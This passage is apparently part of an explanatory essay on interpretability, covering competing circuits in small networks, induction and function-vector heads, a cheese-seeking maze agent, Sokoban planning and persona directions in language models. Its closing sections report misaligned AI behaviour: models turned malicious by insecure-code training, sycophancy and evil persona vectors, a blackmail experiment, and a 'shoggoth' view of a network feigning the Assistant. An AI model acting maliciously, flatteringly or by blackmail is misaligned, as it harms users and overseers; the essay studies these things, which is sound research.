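The surviving circles also work together. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, the network could no longer add, and it needed three to bring the loss close to zero. When they instead started training with only the circle that would normally have become strongest, the network revived others and finished with four. It could learn the task with two circles if they were the two that normally became strongest, but not with two random ones.

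The strongest recent result is a proof by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, that frequencies compete within each neuron. They trained a network of 512 neurons on addition modulo *p* = 23, which has 11 frequencies. Each neuron began with a random mixture of frequencies and ended with one. They prove that the winner is the frequency with the best combination of large starting size and close alignment between the neuron's input and output weights. An early lead compounds because the gradient for each layer's weights depends on the size of the other layer's weights.

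Each neuron kept only one frequency, but all 11 survived across the whole network, so a researcher would find a clear winner only by looking at single neurons. These results aren't directly comparable with the three to five circles in the earlier study, because He and colleagues mostly trained on every possible problem and gave each number its own input. Their theory relies on simplifying assumptions, including small starting weights.

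The training method affects how many neurons the winning solution uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same periodic computation in anything from a small group of neurons to nearly all of them. The number of neurons varied widely between learning rules but little between random seeds. A compact circuit may therefore reflect the training method rather than the task.

### The Clock and the Pizza

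Networks that use the same circles can still use them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers in a way that adds their angles. The Pizza averages their positions and determines which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. For one circle, the logits for a possible answer *c* are

Clock = cos(w(a + b − c))  Pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

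where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. On a 12-hour clock, *w* is 30° and the right answer gets these logits:

| Problem | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 = 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on 1 + 7 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its centre. Using several circles can make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

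Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in a standard one-layer transformer and the Pizza in a similar network whose attention pattern was fixed. In the second network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They then trained networks between the two extremes. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to do so. Some networks may use both algorithms, on different circles.

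One network may have contained a remnant of an earlier solution. Its three main circles gave 99.7% accuracy on their own, while three others gave only 16.7%. The weaker circles suited the problems that the main ones handled worst. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker circles formed early to help with those problems and that weight decay later made them unimportant. Removing each group at successive checkpoints would test this.

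*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza carry out the same abstract algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves only one number. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one mechanism or two depends on how "mechanism" is defined, as with the copying circuits.

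### Two strategies with shared parts

*In-context learning* means using examples in a prompt to do a task, without changing the weights. Attention heads called *induction heads* can do a simple form of it by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came after it.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each input contained two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the network to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third. The network could copy the label of the matching character, which is in-context learning, or recall the class's label from training. The recall strategy that emerged worked only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt.

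Singh and colleagues told the strategies apart by swapping the two labels in the prompt, so that copying would give the swapped label and recall would give the one from training. Copying dominated at first. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and recall dominated after that.

Singh and colleagues located the change by combining layers from different checkpoints. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints hardly changed behaviour, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint and let the second keep developing, the balance between the strategies stayed the same. The first layer therefore determined which strategy dominated. Its heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, while recall reused the second-layer heads that had supported copying.

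The shared layer also helped copying to emerge. A new network learned slowly from data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly when given the second layer from the end of the original network's training. That layer had once been part of the copying circuit, so the researchers repeated the test with networks trained only on recall. Second layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still made copying learnable, but earlier and later ones didn't. Once recall was fully formed, switching back to the original data did not bring copying back.

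They summarised these interactions in a small model:

loss = (L_copy + μ) L_recall + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

Both losses depend on the same two shared vectors. Copying also needs the vector *a*, and recall needs *d*, which is longer and so takes more time to learn. The last term penalises having both copying and recall. If μ is positive, copying develops first but can't bring the loss to zero alone, so recall later replaces it. If μ is zero, copying stays stronger than recall.

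This suggested that copying would last if it worked as well as recall. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching character in the prompt identical to the one to be labelled, instead of another drawing of the same class. Copying then persisted, as the model predicted, both in the small network and in a 12-layer transformer on a similar task.

A circuit's own starting strength isn't always enough to predict whether it will win. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examined three possible induction circuits, each using a different pair of layers. To win, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting value in a part used only by one of its rivals. The paper suggests that this rival held back the third circuit, which allowed the circuit in layers 1 and 2 to win.

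### Induction heads and function-vector heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, even in large models. Researchers later found *function-vector heads* (FV heads), whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. If the examples pair words with their opposites, adding these outputs to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples can make the model give opposites.

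Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored each head for induction by how strongly it attended to the right token in repeated random text. To get its FV score, they shuffled the labels in a prompt's examples, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

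The top 2% of heads on each score overlapped little, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top induction heads while keeping the top FV heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads hurt performance on tasks with ten examples only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing FV heads hurt it much more.

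The earlier work had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with over 345 million weights, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that FV heads mattered more for early tokens in a text and induction heads for later ones, both in a model that gained layers during training and in another that reused layers.

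Yin and Steinhardt followed induction heads and FV heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many FV heads had scored high on induction earlier in training, but no head changed in the other direction. The induction mechanism remained in other heads.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided between the two. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, since removing FV heads with low induction scores still harms performance considerably. But the stepping-stone account doesn't explain why some FV heads never scored high on induction.

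### From small tasks to language models

Small tasks let researchers establish causes. Ding and colleagues could list every circle in advance, change one, and repeat the training many times. Such experiments show that competition can occur during training and that starting strength, data and weight decay can each affect the outcome. Nobody has a comparable list of possible circuits for a language model, so researchers could miss one that faded before they looked.

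The competition may also be less clear-cut in language models. Varma and colleagues explain that modular addition has a group of inefficient memorising circuits that are learned quickly and a group of efficient generalising circuits that are learned slowly, with nothing in between. Language draws on many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and facts, which are probably learned at different speeds. None of them predicts the training text perfectly on its own, so their efficiency is harder to define. Gradual improvement would then be more likely than a sudden jump.

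Model size can also change which heads matter most. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads and FV heads mattered about equally for learning from examples. FV heads clearly mattered more only in larger models. A ranking found in a small network therefore needs to be checked at several sizes.

Language models do allow some of the same interventions. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects FV heads. If FV heads then formed late or not at all, that would support the stepping-stone account. If they formed as usual, induction would be an earlier solution that the later one doesn't depend on.

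## Looking for competing goals inside a trained agent

The heads and features described so far mostly belong to networks that predict text. An *agent* is a network that chooses actions, such as moves in a maze, and its components might favour actions that serve different goals. Researchers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, which gives a numerical reward for success and adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to the reward more likely. An agent that always gets the reward in training might be pursuing the object that earns it, a place where that object usually is, or both.

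### Three accounts of a trained agent

Shard theory holds that reward training tends to produce several goals in one agent. Alex Turner, one of its proponents, listed its main claims in the discussion of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023), an online post. According to Turner, each goal influences the agent's actions only in some contexts, and researchers can predict which goal will be active from how closely the situation resembles those in which training rewarded that goal. Each goal also consists of smaller pieces that researchers can manipulate separately, so a "shard" is roughly a subpolicy.

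On a rival account, the agent contains one planner with one objective, and it works out which actions best serve that objective. On another, a single tangled circuit turns observations into actions, and nothing inside it corresponds to a goal. The accounts predict different results when researchers intervene on an agent that sometimes pursues A and sometimes B:

| Account | Weaken what tracks A | Weaken what finds routes | What choices in new situations depend on |
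|---|---|---|---|
| Several subpolicies | Less pursuit of A, B intact | Harms one goal, or both if they share it | Resemblance to past rewarded situations |
| One planner | Plans as if A were missing | Harms both | How much each outcome is worth and how far away it is |
| Tangled circuit | Harms A and B together | No such part to weaken | No simple rule about A and B |

Weakening whatever tracks A can provide evidence against the tangled circuit, but it can't distinguish subpolicies from a planner, because a planner that no longer tracks A will also head for B.

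Pursuing different things in different places also doesn't show that an agent has competing goals. Suppose a planner values cheese at 10 and a corner of the maze at 8, and multiplies each value by 0.9 for every step needed to get there. If the cheese is 5 steps away and the corner 4, the cheese is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 and the corner 8 × 0.9⁴ = 5.2, so the planner goes to the cheese. If the cheese is 10 steps away instead, it is worth only 3.5, so the planner goes to the corner. This planner would ignore straight-line distance, so if an agent is more attracted to cheese just behind a wall than to cheese that is the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line, it isn't a planner of this kind.

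### Cheese or corner

The maze study tested these ideas on an existing network. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the formal paper from Turner's project, mainly studied one of them. During this network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

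The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so its activations form grids, called channels, that roughly match the layout of the maze. The network has no memory and receives an image of the whole maze at every step.

When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In a few mazes it went to neither, which led Turner and colleagues to conclude that its goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner". They show one maze in which the agent detours four squares for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't detour two squares for cheese further from the corner.

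To find out what the choice depends on, Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. They then predicted the outcome from three distances using logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

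| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All but the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All but the steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| All but the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Predicting from the three distances gives 38% fewer errors than the constant guess. The losses in the last two rows are small, partly because the two distances from the decision square to the cheese are closely correlated (0.89), so each can substitute for the other.

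Correlated features had already caused one mistake. The original post reported that the agent also seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from the corner. This surprised the team, and a reader warned that even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading when features are correlated. The team then repeated the regression on 2,000 random divisions of the data. Only the coefficients for the three distances in the table always kept the same sign, and the team dropped this fourth influence as a statistical artifact.

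Of the features, the straight-line distance to the cheese bears most directly on the planner account, but the evidence for it is the weakest. In the discussion of the post, Turner and colleagues report that it did not improve some regressions on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also fitted the three distances to 13 of the networks, each trained with the cheese in a region of a different size. In all 13 networks, more steps to the cheese made the agent less likely to reach it. A greater straight-line distance had this effect in only nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

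The influence of the distance from cheese to corner is much more reliable, since it had the same sign in all 13 networks. Shard theory explains it by how closely a maze resembles the training mazes, where the cheese was always near the corner. But a single objective might also explain it, if the agent values being near the corner at every step, also values the cheese, and hasn't learned that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would give up little by collecting cheese near the corner on the way. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent has two subpolicies.

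### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and picked out 11 in which a patch of positive activations moved when they moved the cheese.

To test whether these channels carry the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If location is all that matters, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place, and 40% of the time when it was in a different place.

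A broader measure gave a weaker result. It averages the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in a maze:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels depend on where the cheese is. But even when the cheese hasn't moved, replacing them disturbs behaviour more than replacing the other channels does, so they seem to carry something besides its location. The researchers point out that they may have picked unusually influential channels. Averaging over every square also hides large changes at the few squares where the agent has to choose.

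### Redirecting the agent

If later layers use these channels to decide where to go, editing the channels should redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues changed no weights and only one of 32,768 activations, which they set to +5.5. The activation was in channel 55, at the position that corresponds to a chosen square. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese.

They measured success over whole mazes by the *normalised path probability*, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions on the shortest path to the target:

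P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For a path of four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.22 and P is 0.68. The mean makes long and short paths comparable, but it can look more impressive than the behaviour behind it. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares without cheese, the average P was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would walk straight to a target ten steps away less than 3% of the time. (It might still arrive by a less direct route.)

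The edits worked best when the target was near the path from the agent's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. Turner roughly estimated, without checking statistically, that they succeeded about 50% of the time for targets in the top left and 14% for targets in the bottom right. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

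One reader of the post asked why the researchers called channel 55 part of a motivation when it might only represent where the cheese is. Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a location that normally contains the cheese. By that definition, the channel is part of the motivation because altering it changes where the agent is drawn. A teammate added that different channels seem to start slightly different cheese-seeking computations. Channel 42, for example, redirects the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

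A planner also needs to represent where the cheese is. If researchers edited that representation, the planner would head for the wrong square, much as this agent did. Redirecting the agent therefore shows that its actions depend on the channels, but not that the channels belong to a cheese subpolicy. Finding a component that changes how strongly the cheese attracts the agent, without changing the cheese's apparent location, would be more informative.

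### The corner goal

Turner and colleagues came closer to this by subtracting a "cheese vector". They recorded the activations with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese present and once with it absent, and took the difference. For example, if two activations are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 1). They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step.

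In 100 mazes, the subtraction made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect. The same vector worked in another maze if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. After the subtraction, the agent often behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. These results suggest that the subtraction mostly hides the cheese from the agent, although in some mazes subtracting the vector and removing the cheese produced different behaviour.

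To make a vector for the corner, Mini and colleagues altered each maze so that its path reached further into the top right. They used the difference in activations between the altered maze and the original as a "top-right vector". Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. When they added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, they got both effects at once.

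The 11 channels serve only the cheese goal. Mini and colleagues didn't identify any channels for the corner, and none of their edits weakened the agent's pursuit of the corner while leaving its pursuit of the cheese intact. The maze study therefore has only half of a double dissociation. The subpolicy for reaching the corner might be a separate set of channels, or simply what the network does when no cheese is nearby. In the second case, the cheese would override a default rather than compete with an equal goal, much as familiar names override a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

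### Whether the network was too weak

In an online discussion of the regression analysis, one critic argued that the network was too weak to provide much evidence about more capable agents. The critic expected a stronger learning method, such as DreamerV3, which also learns a model of its environment, to produce an agent that found the cheese in over 90% of new mazes. On this view, the odd influence of distances is a sign of incomplete learning, and a single objective describes agents more accurately as they improve.

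Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task. It had trained until it reached the cheese in nearly every episode, and a network with a quarter as many channels per layer had learned to do the same. Another network, trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region, still sometimes went to the corner, even though that region covers many mazes entirely. Turner agreed that placing the cheese on 25 squares scattered across the maze might produce a more general cheese-seeker.

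The reply shows that the agent's behaviour wasn't due to a lack of training or capacity, but not that other learning methods would produce the same kind of agent. Neither side ran the experiment with DreamerV3. Turner also said that search is very awkward to implement in a deep convolutional network. If so, finding no planner in such a network is weak evidence about whether reward training tends to produce planners.

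### Learned planning in Sokoban

Better evidence on this point comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that solves puzzles with four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent has no built-in planner or model of the game, but its design lets it repeat its computation, running through three recurrent layers three times before each move.

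Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They guessed that the agent would represent, for each square, whether and from which direction it will next step onto the square, and whether and in which direction it will next push a box off it. They trained linear probes to predict these facts from the 32 activations at each square. The probes did far better than probes given only the puzzle itself, and their predictions for the whole board often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

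The agent developed these routes as it computed, extending some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and it could extend several at once. When the researchers kept the agent still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the agent abandons a route that wouldn't work or sends a box to a different target.

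To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles that the agent could solve by a short route, which it normally took, or a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the longer one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

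| Layer | Walking the long way, probe vectors | Walking the long way, random vectors | Pushing a box the long way, probe vectors | Pushing a box the long way, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

In most cases, random vectors also worked fairly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can drive the agent away from it. Their success varied greatly between sets, and the probe vectors did better at every layer.

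Editing the channels in the maze agent changed its destination, while editing the plan in the Sokoban agent changed its route but it still put the boxes on the targets. The planner account predicts the Sokoban result, because it expects an edit to the plan to change how the agent reaches its goal but not the goal itself. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies the same family of agents in more detail and traces how their convolutional weights construct the plan.

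The Sokoban results don't refute shard theory. Turner allows that a shard can take account of predicted consequences, and denies only that the agent pursues one fixed objective in every situation. Bush and colleagues didn't test that, because their puzzles never made the agent choose between putting boxes on targets and something else that had correlated with reward in training, such as moving boxes towards one side of the board. An agent could plan well and still switch between two goals.

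The contrast between the two studies may be due to the tasks as well as the architectures. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built from a residual convolutional network, which is closer to the design of the maze network. Sokoban may favour planning because mistakes are often permanent, whereas an agent in a maze can turn round.

### Characters in language models

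After a language model learns to predict text, developers post-train it to respond as a helpful assistant, partly by reinforcement learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns from text to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, the goals behind an AI system's behaviour are mostly those of the character it simulates.

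Their main evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. A model trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests may later express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so this training makes the model simulate a more malicious character. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the broad change didn't occur, even though the code was the same. A simple version of shard theory predicts a new influence that is active mainly in coding, where training rewarded it. The persona account fits these results better because it explains both why the change spreads beyond coding and why asking for insecure code prevents it.

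Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI study that looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of this broad misalignment. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after the training that produced it. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over the misalignment. Misaligned behaviour increased when the researchers strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it. In the original training text, the same feature was active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so post-training seems to have used a representation that already existed.

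Another 2025 study, by Anthropic, found "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these vectors to the activations produced the trait. System prompts, examples in the prompt and further training could all shift a model along the same directions. The vector for evil could be split into autoencoder features, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

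There are several views on whether the character is the only thing in the model with goals. Marks and colleagues arrange them by how much agency they give to the rest of the network:

- On the *operating system* view, the network only runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the characters.
- On the *router* view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate. If the developer rewards engagement, this mechanism might keep switching to whichever character holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters has that goal.
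- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them.

A router would resemble component C in the verb-agreement example, because it would determine which character's preferences count. Researchers who looked only for directions that represent character traits could miss it.

Marks and colleagues observe that, outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text as a purely predictive model would. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given only a request for a poem about cats, it continued the request as part of a programming file. They count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a network with its own goals might be expected to show them outside the chat format.

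But they also found that some of the Assistant's preferences influence text the model writes as the user. In one prompt, the user proposed to toss a coin, then ask a probability question if it landed heads or request help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model had to continue the user's message at the point where the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the probability of heads at 88% and tails at 1%. Over many variants, it favoured whichever outcome led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training did not. This doesn't show which components are responsible for the preferences.

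### Subpolicy, setting or summary

Adding a direction can change a model's character, but this doesn't show what the direction does. It might be part of a subpolicy, or a setting that affects many circuits. Or it might only summarise the context, for example by recording that the conversation has turned hostile, while other components respond to the hostile words directly.

Suppose the direction is for sycophancy, and a user who asks for comments on an essay says they despise flattery. Agreeing with everything would not please them.

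| The direction is | Strengthen it in ordinary conversations | Strengthen it with this user |
|---|---|---|
| A subpolicy for winning approval | More flattery | More criticism |
| A setting for an agreeable manner | More flattery | More flattery |
| An unused summary of the context | Little change | Little change |

Steering with the persona directions changes behaviour, which indicates that later components use them. But adding a vector can activate a pathway that is normally idle. Better evidence is that weakening the toxic persona feature reduced misalignment, because this intervention acts on activity the model already had. The directions also respond to context, since a system prompt can shift them.

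These directions look more like settings than subpolicies. The tendency to make things up has no obvious goal, and the insults and conspiracy theories grouped under "evil" don't all lead to the same result. A subpolicy should favour different actions when different actions serve its goal, but the findings described above don't include a test of that. A direction can also change a model's behaviour by changing how the model interprets its situation. In the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the directions that researchers removed stood for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which aren't goals.

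Some directions may still belong to subpolicies. A model that simulates a character in a story has to choose words that fit the character's goals. Marks and colleagues argue that this requires the model to represent the character's goals and beliefs. A direction for "evil" might then switch on several subpolicies, which researchers would have to look for among the components that read the direction.

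### A test for competing goals

To test whether an agent has two goals, researchers need situations in which the goals conflict, a separate intervention on each goal, and predictions of the agent's choices in situations they haven't used before. For example, a hypothetical agent might collect coins and look for exits, but in some mazes have time to reach only a coin or an exit.

The researchers begin with mazes that contain only a coin or only an exit, to check that the agent can pursue each one alone. They then take mazes that contain both, use half of them to find a component for each goal, and keep the other half for testing. Next, they halve each component's contribution in turn.

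| Component halved | Reaches a coin when there is no exit | Reaches an exit when there is no coin | Chooses the coin when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96% | 95% | 65% |
| Coin | 70% | 94% | 40% |
| Exit | 95% | 68% | 79% |

This would be the double dissociation that the maze study lacks. It would be evidence against a tangled circuit, in which weakening one pursuit should harm the other. But a planner that stored separate values for coins and exits could produce the same results.

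To tell a planner from subpolicies, the researchers need situations in which the two would choose differently. They could lengthen the path to the coin without changing how near it looks, then change how near it looks without changing the length of the path. They could also watch what the agent does after it sets off. With each step towards the coin, a planner with fixed values finds the coin more attractive and the exit less attractive, so it shouldn't turn back unless it discovers something new. A subpolicy for coins might lose its influence if the path led into a part of the maze where coins never appeared in training, and the agent would then turn back without having discovered anything new.

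Finally, the researchers should predict choices from measurements inside the network. Suppose that at the decision square the coin component adds 2.0 to the logit for the coin's path and the exit component adds 1.4 to the logit for the other path. If nothing else affects the choice, the agent should choose the coin with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)) = 65%. Halving the coin component should lower this to 40%, as in the table. If the components contribute 1.1 and 1.9 in a new maze, the prediction is 31%. These predictions should be more accurate than a regression on visible distances, which was right 82.4% of the time in the cheese mazes. Otherwise the researchers haven't learned anything from the components that they couldn't have learned by watching the agent.

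The same test would work in a language model, but the researchers would have to vary the means as well as the goals. To study honesty and approval-seeking, they could start with users who want praise for a poor essay, where the two goals conflict, and find a component for each. They could then predict what the model will say to users who respect only harsh critics. Weakening the approval component should make the model more critical of the first group's essays and less critical of the second's. If it makes the model more critical of both, the component controls a manner of speaking rather than a goal.
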